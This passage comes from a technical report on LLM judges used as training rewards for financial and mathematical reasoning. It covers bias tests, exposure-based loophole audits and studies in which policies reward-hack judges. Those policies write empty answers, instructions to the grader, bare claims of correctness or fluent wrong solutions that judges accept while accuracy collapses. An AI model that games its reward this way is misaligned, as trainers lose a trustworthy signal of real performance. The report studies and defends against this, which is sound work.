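Agreement with experts, like reliability, falls when the answers are closer in quality, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Most of these comparisons use outputs from different systems, not several answers by one policy to the same prompt.

In the following example, the judge's errors are the same for both sets of answers and unrelated to their quality.

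| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's error | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.04 | |
| Four systems: expert's score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | |
| Four systems: judge's score | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One policy: expert's score | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | |
| One policy: judge's score | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The judge ranks the four systems in the correct order, but among the single policy's answers, it ranks the worst one second. GRPO would give that answer an advantage of 0.22 and the second-best answer −0.65.

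More generally, if true quality has a standard deviation of *q* and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of *e*, then

correlation = *q* / √(*q*² + *e*²)

With *q* = 0.20 and *e* = 0.15, the correlation is 0.80. If both quantities are normally distributed, the judge orders about 80% of random pairs correctly. If *q* falls to 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.32 and the share of correctly ordered pairs to 60%. A judge can therefore do very well on a benchmark and still provide a reward only slightly better than chance.

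ICBCBench's published results show how much a few weak systems can contribute to a correlation. Each of the 19 systems has one score for factual questions with known answers and another for its reports, based mostly on a judge. On the English tasks, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.39, but this falls to about −0.07 without the three systems that answered 5% or fewer of the factual questions correctly.

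Haque and colleagues' test is the closest to the training situation because they also report agreement separately for each agent. GPT-5's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 across agents. But each agent's eight reports covered eight different companies, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

A more relevant test would use the policy's own outputs. The developer could sample eight answers to each of 50 training prompts and ask two experts to rank each set without seeing the judge's scores. Each set contains 28 pairs. The developer would report the share of pairs that the judge orders correctly, counting only those on which the experts agree. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the developer should calculate the confidence interval with the prompt as the unit. Grading one FrontierFinance spreadsheet took people more than 2.5 hours, but ranking eight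 short rationales should take much less.

### Biases that could affect any judge

A developer also can't tell from an agreement figure why the judge and the experts differ. To test whether a feature affects the score, the developer can write two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature and have the judge score each separately. The first five features in the examples below could matter in any subject, and the last three are specific to finance.

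| Feature | First version | Second version | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | States that lower input costs raised the margin | Adds two sentences that repeat the point | Give the same score |
| Confident tone | "Lower costs probably explain the rise" | "Lower costs clearly explain the rise" | Not raise the score unless the evidence is conclusive |
| Model family | Wording by a model related to the judge | Wording by an unrelated model | Show no more preference than an unrelated judge |
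| Order of inputs | Evidence on sales before evidence on debts | Debts before sales | Give the same score |
| Precise figures | "About 70 basis points" | "70.42 basis points", from margins published to one decimal place | Not raise the score |
| Hindsight | A sound case for a stock that later rose | An equally sound case for one that later fell | Give the same score |
| Familiar company | A well-known name | An invented name with the same accounts | Give the same score |
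| Optimism | A buy recommendation after earnings rise | A sell recommendation after an equal fall | Give the same score if the reasoning is equally strong |

A correlation between length and score is weak evidence that a judge favors long answers for their length, because the longer answers may be better. In FrontierFinance, GPT-5.4 generated about 182,000 output tokens per task, Opus 4.6 about 128,000 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 57,000, and the judge ranked them in the same order. But the human graders also ranked GPT-5.4 above Opus 4.6. None of the five studies reports the effect of length with the content held fixed, so the size of this bias in financial judges is unknown.

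ICBCBench gives reason to suspect that a confident tone can sway the judge, but it doesn't measure this bias. Grok-3-deepsearch answered only 10% of the English factual questions correctly, yet scored 56.43 out of 100 for its reports. Li and colleagues call this an "illusion of competence", in which fluent writing hides factual weakness. But the factual questions and the reports covered different tasks, so the contrast doesn't show that the judge rewarded false statements.

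Deep FinResearch Bench shows a similar contrast between the grades reports received and how well their sources supported them. The judge, GPT-5, gave Gemini's reports the highest average grade of the four agents, 2.31 out of 4, although their cited sources supported only 69.6% of their claims. OpenAI's reports had the best support, at 86.0%, but tied for the lowest grade, 2.02. The judge was grading coverage, coherence, assumptions and depth, not checking sources, so this mismatch isn't necessarily an error, but it would be if a developer used the grade as a reward for accuracy.

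Scoring style and substance separately may help. In CNFinBench's compliance questions, the judges gave the models an average of 3.24 for use of terminology but 2.86 for agreement with policy. The judges could evidently tell fluent legal vocabulary from a correct account of the law, at least when the rubric had a separate score for each.

**Self-preference.** Krumdick and colleagues report significant self-evaluation bias in their judge, Sonnet 4.6, and excluded Sonnet's own outputs from one analysis. They do not say how large the bias was. The judge gave Sonnet 4.6 an average of 84.0% and Opus 4.6 83.0%, but without human grades for Sonnet's outputs, we can't tell how much the bias raised its score.

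Comparing scores from two judges can separate self-preference from a real difference in writing. Suppose a model related to judge A and a model related to judge B each reword the same answer. Judge A scores the two versions 0.84 and 0.78, while judge B scores them 0.80 and 0.79. Both judges score the first version higher, but A's margin is 0.05 larger (0.06 minus 0.01). That 0.05 is the combined self-preference of the two judges, because B's preference for its own family would shrink B's margin. A third judge, unrelated to either model, would help to separate A's self-preference from B's.

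In a GRPO group, all the answers come from one policy, so a judge's fixed preference for that policy's model family mostly cancels out. The bias still matters if some answers sound more like the judge than others do. Ding and colleagues avoided using a model to grade itself, which is sensible in a benchmark, but a judge could still prefer other models in its family.

**Order of inputs.** Park and colleagues' judge compared pairs of conversations from two advisers and saw each pair in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts cancels any constant preference for the conversation that comes first. The published win rates do not show how often the verdict changed with the order, so they do not measure this bias.

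Most training judges score one answer at a time, so the order of the evidence, reasoning and decision is what matters. If every answer in a group comes with the same evidence in the same order, much of the effect of order should cancel out. It may not in a system like Trade-R1, where the selected passages depend on the policy's output. The developer can test for this by shuffling the passages and rescoring the same answer.

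Rubrics often encourage numbers, for good reason. Haque and colleagues told their judge to look for assumptions with specific magnitudes and time horizons, and to mark down analysis without quantified sensitivity tests. But a judge that can't check the numbers may score an answer as rigorous just because it includes them.

In the same study, cited sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones for all four agents in the main set of reports, and for three of the four in a second set. In the main set, the share of claims supported ranged across agents from 50.2% to 84.9% for numerical claims and from 61.9% to 89.4% for descriptive ones. Krumdick and colleagues also found AI-built balance sheets that balanced only because the system had inserted implausible, invented values. These findings show why a judge's preference for precision would be harmful, though they don't measure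 that preference. A program that checks each figure against the evidence would be a better defence than another instruction in the judge's prompt.

### Biases particular to finance

**Knowledge of later market results.** Trade-R1's training briefings run from July 2024 to June 2025. A judge trained on later text could have learned which companies did well, and might score arguments for those companies higher. Its similarity score would then partly reflect the luck that Sun and colleagues wanted it to filter out. For example, a takeover bid that no reader of the briefing could have foreseen might raise the score as well as the return.

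None of the five studies measures hindsight in a judge. Haque and colleagues generated their AI reports after the fact, but told the agents to use only information available when the matching professional report appeared, and nearly all the citations met this rule. The rule doesn't control for later information in the agents' or the judge's training data. Park and colleagues set their test period after the January 2025 knowledge cutoff of the model that wrote the commentary. Their judge's cutoff was August 2025, so its training data may have included some of the news from the start of the test period.

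A developer could check the judge for hindsight bias by measuring the gap between its scores for stocks that later rose and stocks that later fell, separately for dates before and after its training cutoff. Good reasoning may lead to more winning picks, so some gap is reasonable in both periods. If the quality of the reasoning is similar in the two periods, a larger gap before the cutoff suggests hindsight bias.

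**Preference for well-known companies or sectors.** The available samples are poorly suited to finding this bias because they lack obscure companies for comparison. Haque and colleagues used only S&P 500 companies, from three sectors, and the tasks that people graded in FrontierFinance involve companies such as Merck, Carnival and AutoZone. High agreement with experts on these samples therefore does not show that the judge grades answers about unfamiliar companies fairly. Park and colleagues cite evidence that language models have different tendencies in investment analysis, but that evidence is about models making investment decisions, not grading other models' explanations.

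To test directly whether a company's fame affects the judge's score, the developer can replace a famous company's name with an invented one in both the answer and the evidence, leaving the figures unchanged. The test should use events after the judge's training cutoff. With earlier events, the invented name would also keep the judge from recalling the share price, so a change in score could come from either familiarity or hindsight. Testing for a sector preference requires matched cases from different sectors, because changing a bank into a software company would also change what its accounts mean.

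**Optimism.** AI-written research tends to be too optimistic. In the main set of reports that Haque and colleagues evaluated, the agents' target prices averaged 10.0% to 33.6% above the actual price three months later, compared with 8.0% for the professional analysts. A judge built from a similar model may treat such forecasts as normal, but the study did not test this. The overly generous grades in FrontierFinance don't establish it either, because a judge can be lenient about a spreadsheet without being optimistic about a company.

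The mirror-image test needs care because a rise and a fall of the same size are not always equally informative. A dividend cut may reveal more about a company than an increase of the same amount. The safest pairs require only arithmetic and a decision rule stated in the prompt, such as buying if projected earnings rise by more than 5% and selling if they fall by more than 5%. Any difference between a pair's scores then has little to do with financial judgement.

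### A paired test for length

Suppose a developer takes one answer to each of 200 training prompts. An editor writes a padded version of each answer, about 50% longer, by restating points already in it. A second person checks that the padding adds no fact, calculation or caveat. The judge then scores all 400 texts in separate calls, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which version is being scored.

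The short versions average 0.78 and the padded ones 0.81, so the mean difference is 0.03. If the 200 individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is

0.10 / √200 = 0.0071

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.03 ± 0.014, or 0.016 to 0.044. The judge very probably rewards something about the padded versions. To check that this is their length and not the editor's style, the editor should also rewrite some answers without making them longer. If those gain 0.03 as well, padding is not the cause.

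The importance of the difference depends on its size relative to the spread of scores in a GRPO group, so it can matter even though it looks small on a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses the true spread and judge noise from the previous section's example. It assumes that half the answers in each group are padded and that padding is unrelated to quality.

| Stage | True spread | Calls averaged | Spread of scores | Padded minus short, in advantage |
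|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.15 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.19 |
| Late | 0.03 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.03 | 16 | 0.036 | 0.84 |

Early in training, real differences in quality mostly outweigh the bonus for padding. Late in training, the bonus equals one standard deviation of true quality, so an average answer with padding scores as well, on average, as a short answer one standard deviation better. Averaging more calls reduces the noise but not the bonus, so padding counts for more.

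The developer should decide in advance how large a bias is acceptable. If the limit is a difference of 0.1 in advantage and the late-training spread is about 0.06, the score difference must stay below 0.006. A test with 200 pairs can detect a bias of 0.03, but its margin of error of 0.014 is too wide to show that a bias is below 0.006. Showing that would take about 1,070 pairs, even if the measured difference were zero. If the judge's noise is 0.05 per call, averaging four calls for each version would reduce this to about 670.

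The average can also hide a difference between good and bad answers. If padding adds 0.06 to the scores of the weaker half of the answers and nothing to the stronger half, the mean difference is still 0.03. A uniform bonus would cancel out once the policy padded every answer, but this one would still narrow the gap between weak and strong answers by 0.06. The developer should therefore report the result for each half separately as well, using expert grades to divide them.

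## Auditing the judge for loopholes before training

A paired test measures how much a feature such as padding shifts a judge's scores. A judge may also have loopholes, which are kinds of wrong or empty answers it accepts outright. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges sometimes accept answers with no content, even when the prompt includes the reference answer.

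A developer can't tell from a list of the judge's flaws which ones will matter in training, because the policy may never write some of the answers a tester thinks of. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore measured the policy as well as the judge.

### How exposure predicts the first loophole

The *exposure* of a flawed pattern is how often the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Multiplying by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind:

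exposure per step = answers per step × frequency × false-positive rate

Lyu and colleagues tested this measure on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. A judge supplied the whole reward, while a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were right. They used seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters.

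The flawed patterns came from 14 families, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct and instructions to the grader. None contained real mathematical work. To measure false-positive rates, the researchers submitted one example from each family as the answer to 471 problems. The rate for one wording could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points, so the choice of example affects the results.

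The original policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Lyu and colleagues made them more common by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with flawed ones. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. These shares rotated across three starting policies, so every family had each share once. A judge's false-positive rates stayed the same throughout, so the rotation isolates the effect of frequency. The researchers then sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems to measure the actual frequencies.

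The main experiment had 36 runs, three of which had no flawed answers in the fine-tuning data. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked highest | Probability of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one |
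|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The last column covers 24 runs with four of the judges, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate alone was good at separating dangerous patterns from harmless ones, but exposure was much better at picking out the first dangerous pattern. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate.

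These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs are a cleaner test because each had its own starting policy and the researchers recorded their predictions in advance. They seeded only two patterns per policy, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs that exposure and one of its two factors ranked differently. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs.

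Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. Two of the judges in the study were a base model and a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The verifier had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers), 97.9% against 93.3%. Yet policies exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one. The verifier accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

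### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, as in the study. Pattern A appears in 0.5% of the answers, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Pattern B appears in 3%, but the judge accepts it only 30% of the time.

A: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.15 rewards per step
B: 256 × 0.03 × 0.30 = 2.30 rewards per step

A test of the judge alone would make A look three times as dangerous as B, but the policy should find B first because B has the higher exposure. The lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs was 1.92, which is between the exposures of A and B. Lyu and colleagues also found that the time to exploitation is roughly proportional to one over exposure. Their fitted formula predicts that the policy will exploit B at about step 120, with a 90% range of about 64 to 222.

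That forecast depends on how often the judge accepts the policy's other answers. Under GRPO, a pattern gains on average only if its false-positive rate exceeds the average acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that takes this into account:

frequency × (false-positive rate − average acceptance) / √[average acceptance × (1 − average acceptance)]

The square root is the same for A and B, so only the other two factors affect the comparison. If the judge accepts 10% of all answers, B gets 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 and A gets 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004, so B still comes first. At 20%, B falls to 0.0030 and A to 0.0035. A moves ahead of B above 18%, and the vulnerable judges in the study accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems early in training. Under those conditions, a developer should treat A and B as about equally urgent.

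The study includes a case much like B. In one run, the pattern with the highest exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, compared with an average acceptance rate of 26%, and it never spread. The second score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 versus 0.974). This comparison was a secondary analysis, but the second score needs only one extra measurement.

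### Why hard prompts are more dangerous

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined seeded patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs that combined them with easy problems. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.

Part of the explanation is the size of the advantage. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets

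advantage = √[7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)]

where the standard deviation uses one fewer than the group size in its denominator. On a hard problem, a flawed answer may be the only one of the eight that the judge accepts. Its advantage is then 2.47. On an easy problem, the judge might accept the flawed answer and five correct ones, which gives each of the six an advantage of only 0.54. Across the study's early training steps, an accepted flawed answer carried about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

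Correct answers also raise the average reward that a flawed pattern must exceed to spread. The vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, so a pattern with a false-positive rate of 50% would become less common there. Some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread on easy problems. Greater leniency on hard problems can't explain the difference, because the judges accepted 14.7% of flawed answers on both sets. But the two sets drew on different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

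A financial developer should therefore calculate exposure separately for easy and hard prompts. An average over all prompts could hide a loophole that earns reward only on questions the policy can rarely answer, such as why a company's margin changed when its report gives several partial reasons. If the judge gave partial credit, it would be less common for only one response in a group to earn a reward, but Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject.

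### Seeded patterns and later loopholes

Without seeding, the policy did not exploit the judge in any of the three control runs within 300 steps. Even if the judge had accepted every flawed answer, the policy would have received fewer than 0.03 rewards per step for them. The study therefore shows which loophole a policy exploits once the patterns are present at a few percent, but not how often ordinary training data introduces them. It also covers only one small policy in mathematics.

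Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments fill part of this gap, because they used artificial flaws and natural frequencies. After the tests with "Certainly" and "python", the team repeated the training with various three-word phrases that the model already used. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused accuracy to collapse, while rare phrases of that kind became rarer and did no harm. Common phrases that tended to accompany correct answers only made accuracy level off. The harm therefore depended both on how common a phrase was and on whether it tended to accompany correct or wrong answers, and exposure ignores the second factor.

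Exposure also describes only the start of training. In four of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the pattern exploited first was more frequent but had a lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the other pattern replaced it by step 300, although its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches that pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. Pattern A, with an exposure of 1.15 and a false-positive rate of 90%, could displace B this way.

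Closing one loophole may therefore achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

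### Building a financial audit set

In finance, a program can reject most empty answers, because they lack a value, a unit and a period. Wrong answers that look like right ones are harder to catch. To test whether the judge catches them, a developer can take correct answers and change one thing in each. Suppose a company called Harwell has published accounts that support this answer: "Harwell's net debt fell by $42 million in fiscal 2025, mainly because it sold its packaging division."

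| What changes | Altered answer |
|---|---|
| Sign | Net debt rose by $42 million |
| Unit | Net debt fell by $42 billion |
| Fiscal year | The fall took place in fiscal 2024 |
| Company | The fall was at Norcross, a competitor |
| Unsupported cause | Net debt fell mainly because Harwell cut its dividend |
| Invented figure | The sale raised $57 million, a number that appears nowhere in the accounts |

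An answer that confused a margin's change in basis points with its relative change would be another useful item.

Existing financial benchmarks use similar categories. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on company filings, sorts their mistakes into errors of unit and scale, period, company, metric and calculation. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), financial experts described mistakes that occur in real documents, and a language model inserted such mistakes into other documents. The mistakes varied by document type, with conflicting clauses in contracts and wrong units, dates and calculations in research reports. A developer should likewise read a sample of the policy's wrong answers before settling on the categories.

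The audit set also needs correct answers. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) changed one number at a time in the accounts of 43 large US companies, by between 0.5% and 20%, and asked language models whether the accounts were consistent. Nine of the 14 complete model runs flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts as faulty. A judge that behaved like this would rarely accept a wrong answer, but it would be useless as a reward because it would reject nearly everything. Some of the correct answers should use different wording or another valid format, to check that the judge doesn't reject answers just because they differ from the reference.

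Rounding also affected Panda's results. One model, which flagged none of the unaltered accounts, caught every altered set when the figures were unrounded but only 79.0% when they were rounded as in real accounts. The audit should therefore present figures as the training prompts do. Panda also excluded cases where the model could not see the altered line. An answer about Harwell needs the same care, because changing the year doesn't make the $42 million figure wrong if net debt also fell by that amount in fiscal 2024.

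The audit should test numerical errors both above and below the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues also tested a version of their near-match checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the unrestricted version, but training ended with lower accuracy. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A financial judge that accepts growth figures slightly above the reference but not slightly below could have the same effect, and a single false-positive rate for all numerical errors would not reveal this asymmetry.

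There is some evidence that detection differs by type of error. *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) altered correct answers to financial questions and asked models to mark the errors and name their type. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed errors and false alarms. OpenAI's o3 scored 90.3 for recognising that an answer contained an error, but its scores by type were 83.8 for wrong dates, 63.8 for wrong names, 52.2 for wrong numbers and 29.4 for contradictions. Some of the low scores may mean that the model found the error but named the wrong type, so they aren't false-positive rates. They are still a good reason not to pool the types.

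The precision of each type's rate depends on the number of items of that type. The table gives 95% limits, assuming every item comes from a different prompt.

| Items of one type | Range if the judge accepts 10% | Upper limit if the judge accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% to 21% | 6% |
| 200 | 7% to 15% | 1.5% |
| 471, as in Lyu and colleagues' audit | 8% to 13% | 0.6% |

Fifty items can reveal a serious flaw but can't rule out a moderate one. With 200 items of each of the six types, the audit takes 1,200 judge calls, fewer than five training steps of 256 answers. Scoring the correct answers takes additional calls. Programs can change signs, units and years. People should check the unsupported causes, since a model that invents one may pick a cause that the accounts support.

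The audit should use the same judge, prompt, settings and answer format as the training run. If the judge returns a graded score, the developer can count an altered answer as accepted when it scores above the average of the policy's own answers to that prompt. This threshold is based on GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average, but it is an untested extension of Lyu and colleagues' method.

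To estimate exposure, the developer also needs to know how often the policy makes each error. If the policy gives the wrong fiscal year in 5% of its answers and the judge accepts 20% of those, the exposure at 256 answers per step is 2.56, above the threshold of 1.92 from the mathematics study. But that threshold probably doesn't apply here, because a policy can give an empty answer to any question, while a wrong year takes a different form each time.

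The judge's false-positive rate is more informative when compared with its average acceptance rate. If the judge accepts 60% of the policy's answers to easy prompts, an error it accepts 20% of the time scores below average, and training should make that error rarer. If the judge accepts only 10% of answers to hard prompts, the same error scores above average and may become more common.

Results for individual prompts can also show where the loopholes are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) identifies programming tasks whose tests accept wrong programs before training begins. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit with 16 samples per task predicted where such tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half the problem. In an audit of an LLM judge for financial reasoning, false positives might similarly cluster around a few vague reference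 answers, which would be easier to fix than the judge.

An audit before training can become outdated as the policy changes. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. A list of altered answers also can't cover the fluent wrong answers that a policy may discover only during training.

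### Training the judge on wrong answers

A developer who finds a loophole can add examples of it, labelled as wrong, to the judge's training data. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 that contained only the opening sentence of a solution. After training on both sets, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted an average of 0.1% of the near-empty answers in their tests, compared with 12.6% before training.

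Most of that improvement came from the ordinary graded answers. A judge trained on those alone already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. The extra negatives had more effect on the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did little or no harm to the judge's general accuracy. On 500 answers, its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 with the extra negatives and 0.91 without.

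Simpler changes had mixed effects. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate of a 72-billion-parameter judge from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the larger judge's prompt lowered its rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Fin-R1 also reports better judgements without the question, though leaving it out is safe only if the reference answer is complete on its own.

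Zhao and colleagues measured these rates on fixed answers, not during training. Gupta and Joshi describe one study that used a judge trained on known loopholes as the reward. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and training the judge this way prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found patterns that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The study covered one pairing of policy and judge, so the result may not hold for others.

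*FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a numerical financial claim. The negative examples included documents with altered values, evidence attributed to the wrong year or company, inserted contradictions and missing evidence. After training, the model accepted 85.0% of supported claims, up from 58.2%. The published precision and recall imply that it also accepted 11.7% of unsupported claims, down from 14.8%. With about 900 unsupported claims, that decrease is barely distinguishable from chance.

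Leaving out one kind of negative training example at a time suggests which kinds helped. By the same calculation, the false-positive rate would have been 18.8% without the misattributed evidence and 20.5% without the contradictions. Without the altered values it would have been 10.1%, slightly lower than with them. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the small differences mean little, but examples with wrong years and wrong companies appear to be worth including.

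The improvement in rejecting false claims did not carry over to FinDVer, a separate set of financial claims annotated by experts. There the model accepted 58.4% of supported claims, up from 45.6%, but its implied false-positive rate stayed at 7.2%. Tan and colleagues report much larger gains from fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 86.0 for wrong numbers and 94.3 for contradictions. However, the same procedure created the errors in its training and test data. A developer who trains a judge on an audit set should therefore reserve some types of error for testing, along with real mistakes from the policy.

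## What policies learn when a judge is the reward

Lyu and colleagues had to plant empty answers in their policies' training data because the original model almost never wrote one. A policy can also exploit a judge without planted examples, by writing ordinary solutions with mistakes that the judge overlooks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) measures how fast and how far this exploitation goes in school mathematics.

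### Fluent wrong answers

Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judge was given a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward ran from 0 to 1 and rose with the judge's preference for "yes" over "no". The experiment covered 12 pairings of eight judges with the two policies. A program checked the policies' answers to 200 held-out problems against the answer key, but its results did not affect the reward.

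The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which started at an accuracy of 0.33. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | Held-out answers accepted | Wrong training answers accepted | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.25 |
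| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.21 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance reached 0.91 while accuracy fell to 0.25, so at least 66% of the policy's answers were wrong but accepted. Across all 12 pairs, average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 during training.

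The recipe might have been too weak to teach mathematics, so Wang repeated it with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy's rose by 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero, so its lack of improvement was not specific to the judges. The larger policy did only modestly better than under the best judge, where its accuracy was up by 0.034 at one point. The falls in accuracy under the weaker judges are much larger and harder to attribute to a weak recipe.

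One of these mistakes was an ordinary addition error in an accepted answer. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly found 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but added 5 + 8 + 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best in the study, gave the solution a score of 0.82.

A program that redoes the arithmetic would catch that error but miss most of the others. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang's checker had marked wrong, 127 had their first error in the set-up, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading a quantity. A set-up error in finance might be dividing the rise in revenue by this year's revenue instead of last year's, which gives the wrong growth rate even if every calculation is right. A test for length bias would not have revealed the problem either, since in 11 of the 12 pairs the accepted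 wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

Accuracy on the training samples would have misled a developer too. It rose early in training in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang examined four of these and found that the policy's random samples had mostly just moved closer to the answer that was already most probable. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on sampled answers but by only 0.4 points on most probable answers.

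Policies had less success fooling judges that started with a higher AUC. Across the 12 pairs, the judge's initial AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how far its false-positive rate eventually rose towards 100%. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

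A competing explanation is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon a pair succumbs. Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance contradict this, because the pair with the larger gap succumbed sooner in both, and 3.5 times sooner in one. With only 12 pairs and two to four runs of each, the data can't formally separate the two explanations. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, which is another reason to want a replication.

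### When other judges agree

If a small judge misses such mistakes, one safeguard is to ask another judge. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them without a reference, and then trained on its own preferences. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

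Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in training. In one run, a Llama judge accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge accepted 76% before and 92% after. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer for it to pass, 44% of the wrong answers passed before training and 55% after. This was the mildest of three runs.

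If the three judges had made independent errors, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76) and 47% after it. The actual figures are higher because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. But even with independent errors, the panel would have been poor by the end of training, because each judge was by then accepting so many wrong answers.

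Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's did help. The false-positive rate was 72% when the judge was only instructed to recompute the problem, and 1.2% when it had to commit first. This should work for a change in margin, which has one right value. It makes less sense for a stock pick, because a judge that rejected every choice except its own would only train the policy to copy it.

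Liu and colleagues studied a stronger second judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, on general instructions such as requests for essays. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, only some of which reasoned before giving a score. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

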